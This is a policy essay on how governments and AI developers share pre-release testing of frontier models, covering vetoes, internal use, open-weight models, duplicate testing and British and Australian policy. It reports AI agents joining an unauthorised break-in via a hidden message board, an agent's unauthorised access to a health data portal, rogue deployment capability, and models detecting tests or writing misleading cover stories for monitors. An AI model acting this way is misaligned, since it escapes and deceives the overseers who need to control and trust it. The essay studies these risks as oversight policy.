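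Opponents reply that delay can be dangerous too. The allied governments that lost access to Mythos were using it to find security flaws. While defenders waited for a stronger model, attackers could keep using foreign models, stolen ones or anything released before the rule began. This objection is strongest for cybersecurity, where the same ability helps attackers and defenders. It is weaker for biological weapons, because people can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. Early release to trusted defenders could reduce the danger of waiting, and the June order already allows it.

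A veto could also be abused for political ends. Officials could block a company that had criticised the president, or approve a model with little scrutiny because its developer had supported him. Delaying an application for three months could do nearly as much damage as refusing a licence. CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House, described in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), makes this worry harder to dismiss. A veto would also give people a much stronger reason to try to change the centre's test results.

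A veto could also entrench the largest firms. A start-up that spends $600 million a year on research and earns only $30 million would spend about $400 million on research during an eight-month wait to sell its new model. A large developer would have older products to sell in the meantime, and more lawyers to deal with the regulator. Exempting small companies would solve this problem but could let them release dangerous models. Guaranteeing start-ups a place in the queue would be a better compromise, since it would shorten their wait without making the test less thorough.

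The quality of the tests also matters. Suppose that two of the 40 models are too dangerous to release, and that testers catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, which would be very good for such a young field. On average they would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about half of the models they blocked would be harmless. If a second team with the same error rates retested every flagged model, its mistakes were independent of the first team's, and only models flagged by both teams were blocked, the number of safe models blocked would fall to about 0.1 a year. But about one in five dangerous models would get through, up from one in ten.

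These numbers are invented, but the problem would be similar with other numbers as long as dangerous models were rare. A single bad result therefore seems to be reasonable grounds for a short pause but not for a permanent ban. The pause would give a second team time to check the result and the developer time to show that its safeguards work.

### Limits on a veto

Anthropic's framework has the most developed list of protections against misuse of a veto. An agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. If the danger were imminent, it could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to treat models of equal capability alike and ignore matters unrelated to their risks or test records, and its decisions would be subject to a fast appeal.

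Had these rules applied to the June directive, the Commerce Department would have had to explain to a judge, fairly quickly, why Fable 5's jailbreak was worse than those of other models. If it couldn't, Anthropic would have got its products back. The equal treatment requirement would also have made it harder for the administration to single out a company it disliked.

OpenAI's protections are simpler. The law would cover only the most capable systems, CAISI would face a deadline, and the developer would always make the final decision. These limits would remove most opportunities for political abuse, but the public would have to rely on the developer's judgement when government testers disagree with it.

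The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and limit the emergency power to serious and immediate dangers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tries to keep evaluators from becoming too friendly with the companies. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

One limit Anthropic suggests, "cabined discretion", might go too far. It would let the agency act only on the four listed violations and never on its own assessment of a model's risk. If the NSA found in a classified test that a model could break into water systems, and the private evaluator had missed it, the agency would have no grounds to stop the release. This protects developers from officials who invent a danger, but it also keeps the government from using what it secretly knows when that knowledge is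 most needed. A better rule would let the agency present its own test to a judge in a closed hearing, as the government already does with other classified evidence, and let a cleared expert for the developer challenge the result.

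## What a divided system leaves untested

Officials can block a dangerous model only if somebody has found the danger. When several bodies share the testing, a risk can go unexamined because each assumes another has covered it. Suppose a developer expects the government to test its model for hacking and biological weapons, so it concentrates on loss of control. The government team is short of staff and tests only for hacking, because it has heard the developer employs good biologists. Both decisions are reasonable, but nobody checks whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

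Existing arrangements leave room for this mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the classified assessment under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. A tester that relies on voluntary access can also lose it. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) describes reports in September 2026 that the two companies would not let UK AISI test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. A foreign government that relied on the institute's published tests would have to notice that one was missing.

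Gaps also arise when a law attaches the duty to test to the wrong event, usually the release of a model. A company may use a model for months before releasing it, and other people may change it afterwards. (Models also escape testing by staying below a compute threshold, by coming out after a testing deadline has passed, or by appearing in a country with no mandatory tests.)

### Models used only inside the company

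*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. During such a period, a model may have access that no customer would give it, such as to the company's code, training systems and tests for its next model. A model that misused this access could corrupt the training of its successor.

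Employees also often work with helpful-only versions of models. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that in many cases companies had not deployed internal safeguards. Contractors may have similar access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The best outside evidence comes from a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these models could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The models could not have made such a deployment very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change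 substantially within months, and that summer unreleased models broke into Hugging Face.

The American state laws at least mention internal use. Large developers must send officials their periodic summaries and review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A company could let 200 engineers use a model every day and still classify that use as experimental rather than extensive.

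The EU's code of practice tells companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, but they have to send the AI Office a detailed report only when they put the model on the market. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers most models in internal use, because a company that builds a model into a system for its own use may legally count as having put it on the market. Nobody has tested that argument. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly found that "deploy" could mean more than public release in most of the laws it examined. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is clearer, since it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer.

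A law that requires tests only before release exempts models that companies keep in-house, and this gap may soon matter more. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. Staff have discussed keeping future models for internal use only, though Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If a company responds to a worrying model by keeping it in-house, the law will exempt the models that most need testing.

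### Open-weight models that others alter

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the filters around it and fine-tune away its refusals, so the developer's safeguard tests provide little information about the altered version. Developers can test for this by fine-tuning a copy of the model for harm before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but the results hold only until somebody finds a better fine-tuning method.

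The EU and the American states put most of the responsibility on the original developer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the company would have to use more than 10^25, far more than anyone needs to remove refusals. California also counts only the modifier's own compute.

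American government testers can download open models and examine them without permission, but no law requires them to. CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek show why somebody should. A common jailbreak got the model to comply with nearly all openly malicious requests, even before anyone had altered its weights. There are too many modified versions to test them all, so a public body would do best to sample the most downloaded ones, along with any advertised for hacking or biology.

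### Updates, tools and teams of agents

Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change seemed important enough to report.

SB 53 requires a new report before the release of a "substantially modified version" of a model, as the California Legislature's analysis puts it, but the developer decides what counts as substantial. The European code is more specific and lists access to additional tools, and the use of more computing power while the model is answering, as reasons to update a report. But the provider still judges whether its earlier safety case holds.

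Giving a model a new tool can create a danger that was not in the model itself. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take over the computer it was using, and testers who had only typed questions into a chat window would have missed them. Customers also connect models to tools that the developer has never seen.

Groups of agents are harder still to test. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this. Testing 1,200 agents together costs far more and produces far more records for testers to read.

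### Fraud, discrimination and harm to children

OpenAI's blueprint limits "safety" to catastrophic risks, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and consumer harms. Khan calls this choice defensible, because it covers the catastrophes, but also convenient for AI companies. Anthropic's four risk categories are similarly narrow.

The state laws have the same limit. If a chatbot helped swindlers take $3,000 from each of 500,000 people, the total loss would be $1.5 billion, above SB 53's threshold for property damage. But the law counts only damage from a single incident, and a court might well treat each theft as a separate incident.

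China is the main exception, since its pre-registration tests cover many of these harms. In Europe, the code's required list includes harmful manipulation, and other parts of the AI Act cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring. American laws against fraud and discrimination apply to AI, but they mostly help people after the harm is done.

Child safety shows the risk of waiting to check how companies test their products. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The next month the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. The agency had to request this information even though the products were already in use. A separate California law, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion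 chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require them to hire outside testers.

There is good reason to keep subjects such as hiring bias off the government's list of severe risks, because a virologist with a security clearance should not spend a month on them. But someone else then needs to be responsible for testing them.

### Which scheme covers which gap

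| Gap | EU AI Act and code | US state laws | US federal testing | China's registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Risk assessment under the code, but a detailed report only at market release | Confidential summaries, no outside test | Voluntary, and the executive order's early access depends on a planned release to partners | Not covered |
| Altered open-weight models | Original developer covered, most modifiers not | Original developer covered if above the threshold, most modifiers not | Government testers may examine them but have no duty to | Covered only as part of a public chatbot |
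| Updates, tools and teams of agents | New assessment if the provider considers the change material | New report if the developer considers the change substantial | Voluntary | Company reassesses after important updates |
| Fraud, discrimination and harm to children | Manipulation, plus some specific uses | Outside these laws | Outside the executive order | Many of these harms covered |

In most of the boxes that show some coverage, the company itself decides when the duty applies or carries out the assessment. The EU has the broadest coverage on paper.

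### When a model recognises the test

Dividing the work better between government and companies cannot solve the problem of a model that behaves well because it has detected a test. A government laboratory can use different staff and secret questions, but the model may still detect that it is being tested.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability by asking models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work, and many of the most serious risks also come from agents.

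Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

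Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones are probably better at spotting tests. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Her report gives no measurements, so it's hard to say how common this is.

Mistaking a real situation for a test is also dangerous, because a model that expects a test may act recklessly. In Anthropic's four incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and the models explained away evidence that their targets were real.

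A second team catches the first team's mistakes only if it tends to make different ones. If a model can detect both teams' tests, both teams may make the same mistake, which weakens the case for relying on second opinions. Testers can make their tests more realistic by building them from real tasks. With white-box access, they can also look for internal signs that the model has detected a possible test, suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but somebody has to read customers' conversations, and the monitors may find the danger only after it has caused some harm.

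### Testing before internal use

The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test a model before its developer uses it internally. The main drawback is delay. If a 30-day test had come first, Anthropic's staff would have had to wait until 26 March to use Mythos Preview, less than two weeks before its announcement. Developers would resent the wait, since they use new models to write code and do research.

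It is also hard to say when internal use begins, because a model can pass gradually from an experiment to something the whole company relies on. According to Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, METR dated Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. That would be a simple legal trigger, but ten engineers using a model can do a lot of damage before the rest of the company gets access. A better trigger might be giving the model permission to change the company's code or start training runs without a person's approval.

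Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public have the model for at least 90 days first. Brinton would likewise allow companies to use only released models in their research. Millions of users would find faults that a small team missed. But public release is a poor way to test a model that is good at hacking into banks, because criminals would get it too.

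Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that Anthropic's framework leaves it unclear whether the government could block internal use. The text mostly supports his objection. The section on blocking models refers to fines for "deployment" and bans on "deployment of further covered models" without saying whether that includes deployment inside the company. Elsewhere, though, the framework defines catastrophic risk to include a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", and it requires a developer's six-monthly risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than its public ones.

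An agency could argue that a ban on deployment covers internal deployment, since the framework elsewhere mentions "internal model deployments". It could also rely on the power to restrict "usage" of models that a company has already deployed. A developer could reply that "deployment" means release, as it does in California's law. Congress could settle this by adding "including internal deployment" to the section, though the agency would still need to learn that the model existed.

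### Triggers for retesting

A law could require a new test whenever a model gets new tools, more autonomy or a certain amount of extra training. Each update should be compared with the last tested version. Otherwise, ten updates that each raised a model's score on a hacking test by two percentage points would add up to 20 points without triggering a new test.

Frequent retesting adds to the queue at the testing body, so the developer would have to run a short automated test after most changes and bring in outside testers only when the score changed. That would miss abilities the short test did not measure. It would also miss whatever customers built with the model, unless the developer monitored how they used it.

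### Periodic risk reports

A company-wide report every few months can cover internal models and doesn't depend on a release date. Outside review makes such a report more useful. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

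The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or three times. At twice the speed, the models improve as much in four months as they used to in eight.

METR's wider assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Doing similar work twice a year for four risks at five companies would need about 21 full-time people. Hiring them would be affordable, but they would make up a large share of the evaluators able to do the work.

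The public might still learn little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In the earlier pilot, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to keep good relations with the companies. A legal duty to take part would stop companies from withdrawing unnoticed, and a regulator with the full text could judge whether the redactions were justified.

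### Incident reporting

Incident reporting is the remedy that takes the least work, because a company writes a report only when something has gone wrong. The reports can also reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. But Kwon and Casper argue that a regulator that receives only incident reports learns about accidents and not the ordinary operations that led to them. The company also has to notice an incident before it can report it, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident.

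A lower reporting threshold would help. The Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold in SB 53, although officials learned more about the risk from it than they would have from many formal reports. If the law covered every unauthorised action outside a test environment, companies would have to search their records regularly, and officials would have to sort a few serious cases from many trivial ones.

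### One body for whatever is left over

None of these remedies addresses the risk that a tester assumes somebody else has done the work. To reduce that risk, one public body could keep a register of the most capable models, including internal ones. For each model and each risk, the register would record who ran the last test, when, on which version and with how much access. If UK AISI lost access to a model, the register would show a gap, and the public body would have to find another tester or run the test itself.

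The register would need only a few staff, but testing the risks it lists as unchecked would cost more. At $250,000 per employee per year, a risk that took a dozen testers a month would cost about $250,000 to test. Testing twenty such risks a year would cost $5 million, half of the American testing centre's present budget. The body would also need the power to demand access, and it would have to keep some of the unchecked risks secret so that attackers didn't learn of them.

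A single body can be wrong about which risks belong in the register. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar criticism of the NSA's role under the executive order, since the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as separate assessors. A single body could also set aside part of each year's budget for red-teamers with no assigned risk, who would look for dangers missing from the register.

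## Repeated tests across agencies, states and countries

Several organizations test AI models for the same risks while other risks remain untested. Hacking ability is the clearest case of this overlap, because developers, private evaluators and several government bodies all measure it. A second team may find a flaw that the first one missed, but it could have spent that time on a risk that nobody had examined.

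### Who examines the same model

The invented flagship model from the comparison of schemes is very good at hacking. The table shows who might look at that ability if the developer has agreements with the American and British testing bodies and sells the model in the US, Europe and Australia.

| Body | What it does | Does it run its own tests? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Tests the model and writes the reports | Yes |
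| CAISSI | Tests by agreement | Yes |
| NSA | Runs a classified cyber benchmark | Yes |
| UK AISI | Tests by agreement | Yes |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Tests some advanced models | Possibly |
| EU AI Office | Reads the developer's report and may demand access | Apparently not yet |
| California, New York and Illinois | Require summaries and incident reports | No |

The Australian institute is a recent addition, and has begun safety testing of frontier systems, according to the country's Attorney-General's Department.

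The three states make developers repeat paperwork but not tests. Their requirements are so similar that a developer can probably write one summary of its risk assessments and adapt it slightly for each state. Incident reports are more awkward because the deadlines differ, but a company can send every report by the earliest deadline.

The federal agencies and foreign institutes are more likely to repeat an actual test. The public can't tell whether CAISI and the NSA use each other's results, because the White House has kept the framework secret. In July 2026, before the agencies had finished the framework, OpenAI's Lehane wrote that models were already going through tests and asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach". *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British institute recently found two OpenAI tools could beat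 its hardest hacking exercise in five hours.

### What the repetition costs

No developer or government appears to have published how much staff time it spends on repeated tests. Lehane argues that a "patchwork" of state laws would divert resources from safety, especially at start-ups, but he gives no figure. His point about start-ups is weak when applied to the three existing laws, because most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

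Public budgets are the closest thing to evidence. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, compared what several countries give their institutes. Australia's gets A$29.4 million over four years, Canada's about A$50 million over five, and Singapore's about A$11 million a year, or roughly A$28 million a year in total. If an employee costs A$350,000 a year, the Australian institute could employ 21 people and the three together about 80.

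With 21 people, Australia could run about 25 deep red-teaming exercises a year by Stein and colleagues' lowest staffing estimate, but only two by their highest. An unnecessary test would therefore use a much larger share of its testing capacity than it would in Britain, whose institute receives £80 million a year.

A month-long test by a dozen people costs about $250,000. If the US, Britain and Australia each ran one test of a developer's flagship model for hacking and another for biological weapons, the six tests would cost $1.5 million. Running each test once would cost $500,000. The extra $1 million would be only 0.005% of the developer's $20 billion in revenue.

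Skilled testers and time before a launch are harder to find. Three teams that each need two weeks will take six weeks if they work in turn, or two if they work at the same time. But working at the same time requires the developer to answer questions from all three teams at once, and it puts a version of the model without safeguards in three places that a thief could break into.

### When a second test is worth paying for

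The following example uses invented figures. Each model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw in each of two risks, A and B. A single tester misses 30% of flaws. The correlation between two testers' misses is 0.5, so if one tester misses a flaw, the other is more likely than usual to miss it too.

If *m* is the share of flaws that one tester misses and *r* is the correlation, the share that both miss is:

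*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*) = 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195

Together, two tests of the same risk therefore miss 19.5% of the flaws. If their misses were independent, they would miss only 9%.

Now suppose a government can afford two tests per model and must choose between testing A twice and testing each risk once. Over 1,000 models, the calculation goes as follows:

1. On average, 100 models have a flaw in A and 100 have a flaw in B.
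2. Testing each risk once misses 30 flaws in A and 30 in B.
3. Testing A twice misses 19.5 flaws in A and all 100 in B.
4. The second test of A therefore catches 10.5 more flaws in A, at the price of missing 70 more in B.
5. Doubling up does less harm overall only if a flaw in A is more than 70 ÷ 10.5, or about 6.7, times as harmful as a flaw in B.

When both risks have the same chance of a flaw, this break-even ratio is 1 ÷ (*m* × (1 − *r*)). It depends heavily on the correlation, *r*.

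| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both tests miss | How many times worse A must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 16.7 |
| 1 | 30% | Doubling up never helps |

A ratio of 6.7 is possible for some pairs of risks. An engineered virus could easily do more than seven times the damage of a large data theft, so two biological tests might be a better use of money than one biological test and one data-theft test. But the ratio is hard to reach when both risks could kill thousands of people. In that case, testing a model twice for hacking while nobody tests it for loss of control would be a mistake, unless hacking-related flaws were also much more common.

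The same figures help to show whether a second test is worth buying once every risk has been tested once. If the developer fixes whatever the testers find, a second test prevents a harmful release in about 1% of models (10.5 in 1,000). At $250,000 per test, it pays for itself if a missed flaw does more than about $24 million of damage on average. If only one missed flaw in ten leads to harm, each harmful case would have to cost about $240 million, which is still well below the $1 billion in damage at which California considers an event catastrophic.

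The correlation is the weakest part of the example, because nobody seems to have measured it for AI red teams. An institute could measure it by planting 50 known weaknesses in a model, giving two teams the same access and comparing which weaknesses each team missed. The correlation is probably high when both teams use the same public benchmarks, or when the model can recognise both teams' tests.

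### Reusing results and sharing standards

A government team testing second could spot-check a random sample of the company's logged attacks, then spend the rest of its month on attacks the company never tried. This takes as long as repeating the whole test and should lower the correlation between the two teams' misses. If the correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the share of flaws that both teams missed would fall from 19.5% to 13.2%.

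A tester who reads the company's work may copy its assumptions. If the company's log contains only attacks in English, the government's testers may not think of trying Korean. They could avoid some of this by writing their own plan before opening the log.

Shared standards make test results easier to reuse. A test report should at least give the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. Without those details, an official in Canberra can't tell whether a test done in London applies to the product sold in Australia.

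Britain wants to lead this work, and its AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But if the standards prescribed every question, all the testers would miss the same flaws. It would be better to standardise testers' access to models and how they report results, and let each team choose its own attacks.

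### Joint tests

Governments have tried testing together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In a first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its use of several languages. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results. Two honest laboratories can therefore reach different results for the same model, which is a risk for any country that relies on another's score.

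In a later exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both the safeguards and the AI models used to grade the answers worked better in some languages than in others. A country whose language few testers speak therefore has a good reason to repeat at least part of a foreign test.

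A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The members treated it mainly as a way to improve their methods and did not try to rank the models.

The institutes learned how to test together through these exercises, but the exercises did not replace any national test of an unreleased model. The American and British institutes came closer to replacing separate national tests in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

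Joint testing suits small institutes best. Australia, Canada and Singapore could each contribute a few specialists to one team, which would then have a virologist, several hackers and speakers of more languages than any of the three could hire alone. The developer would need to set up access only once. But a joint team has one plan and one leader, so it runs a single test with more staff, and its members may all overlook the same thing.

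### Recognising another country's test

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's tests instead of repeating them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out in their report on California's law that many governments will want some confidence that a model has been suitably tested before they allow its use. Most of these governments could never test every model themselves.

For a British test of the flagship to count in Australia, officials would need to agree on at least four things:

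- how to confirm that both countries have the same version of the model, with the same safeguards;
- how much of the full report Australia may read, and who must keep it secret;
- which changes to the model require a new test;
- when Australia may reject the result and run its own test.

The second is likely to be the hardest. A tester's most useful evidence may be a working attack, which the developer won't want to send to twenty governments. Allies that already exchange intelligence, such as Britain, Australia and the US, could show the full report to a few officials with security clearances, but other countries would have to trust a summary.

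Recognising another country's test results also spreads that country's mistakes. If politicians in Washington softened a CAISI finding, every country that relied on it would receive the softened version. A sensible compromise is to recognise most results but have a second country retest for the few risks whose harm is far above the break-even ratio. Each country could also test what others are unlikely to cover, such as its own languages or an attack on software that only its hospitals use.

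Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a US-led forum that would set accepted standards and provide expert analysis of risks. According to Lehane, the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This could spare smaller countries a lot of testing, but it would make their access depend on rules written largely in the country that sells the models.

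### Should federal law override state laws?

The US Congress could end repeated testing across states by overriding their laws, which lawyers call preemption. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The act would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use the models.

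A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework under federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. State attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

Supporters of a federal override think the federal government can run such rules better. Lehane adds that legislators often attach extra provisions to win votes, so the laws diverge as more states pass them, and companies would then have to spend time comparing definitions. But he also describes how states can create a national standard without Congress by copying one another, and three large states have mostly done so. The override would therefore save developers little work now and would mainly prevent future differences.

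Opponents fear that preemption would also prevent better laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. He argued that states had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

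The two sides disagree mainly about whether Congress will keep its own law up to date. A single law is simpler if Congress does, but otherwise the override prevents state legislatures, which are the most likely to correct its mistakes, from doing so. The three-year limit partly addresses this risk, though Congress could extend it.

An override would also end some useful experiments early. Illinois will require its first independent audits in 2028. If Congress had passed the draft in early 2027, the override would have lasted until early 2030, and unless federal audits replaced them, nobody would have learned from the first two years of the Illinois audits. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want federal legislators to use California's experience as evidence, which is possible only if California has time to gain that experience.

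The strongest reason for a federal monopoly is that fifty state laboratories would be absurd, but that reason doesn't apply to laws that involve no state testing. Congress could reserve model testing to federal bodies and still let states require reports, audits and whistleblower protection. It could also override each state duty only once an equivalent federal duty was in force, so that developers were always bound by at least one of them.

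### Britain

Countries that import AI models face a different problem, because developers can refuse to sell to them. British ministers have disagreed, at least in tone, about how to respond.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions" in a letter of 23 September 2026 to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee. He promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, official transcript).

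Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, responded in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to access models or stop a release and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. It notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, or any action when officials and a company disagree about a risk. But it acknowledges that most advanced developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

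On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, since Anthropic had just redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had called for governments to intervene.

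In a BBC interview on 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. According to Constantin, he worried about a situation in which Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that no country could pass such a law alone. Britain relies instead on the regulators of each sector, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

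The day before, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to models, including open-weight ones, before release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

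Reynolds's worry is reasonable. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and a developer might delay a launch there rather than prepare for another test. If British banks and hospitals then had to defend themselves with older models, the law could make them less safe. Constantin notes a Guardian report that officials fear UK AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that UK AISI should not become a regulator, because companies and others trust it as an independent technical body.

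But voluntary cooperation hasn't protected British access either. The June export directive cut off allied governments, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld new models from UK AISI in September, even though Britain had no testing law for them to object to. The leading developers still sell in the EU despite its stronger powers, though this may only show that the European market is too large to leave.

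Reynolds's objection is also weaker against a law that accepts foreign tests. Parliament could require a developer to show that an approved body, such as CAISI, UK AISI or a private evaluator, had tested a model for the severe risks. A company whose model had already been tested in America would need to send Britain the evidence, not the model. UK AISI could stay a technical body while another regulator checked the documents. Parliament would still have to decide what to do about a model that no approved body had tested, and blocking it would again risk Britain losing access.

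### Australia

Australia also imports its most advanced models, but on 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a law that would require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies would also have to maintain security throughout development and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties.

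The immediate cause was an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access in June to a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One was that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. Legislation on AI standards should reach parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

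As announced, the Australian requirement would oblige developers to let someone else test their models. Albanese did not say that a model would have to pass before release, which makes the requirement easier for developers to accept than a licence. The burden on them will depend on who counts as an independent evaluator. If Australia requires its own testers, its institute will need far more than 21 people, and companies will have to arrange another round of access. If it accepts British or American tests, most large developers could comply with work they already do.

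The plan will also provide evidence about Reynolds's warning. Australia's market is smaller than Britain's, so developers would find it easier to leave. If the law passes and they keep releasing their newest models there, British ministers will have less reason to fear a similar duty. If they stop, Australia could drop its local test requirement and accept foreign results, provided the law gives its regulator that choice.

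## How divided testing has worked in banking, aviation and medical devices

Other industries have divided testing between governments and companies for decades. Stein and colleagues described who does the checking in nine of them but did not measure how well it works. Bank stress tests, aircraft certification and medical device certification have all failed seriously at times. Europe's compulsory red-teaming of financial firms is newer, but it is the existing scheme most similar to AI red-teaming.

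### Stress tests of American banks

A bank stress test estimates how much capital (mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) a bank would have left after a severe recession. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ran the first one on 19 bank holding companies in 2009. The following year Congress required two kinds of test, one run by the Fed and one by the banks, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

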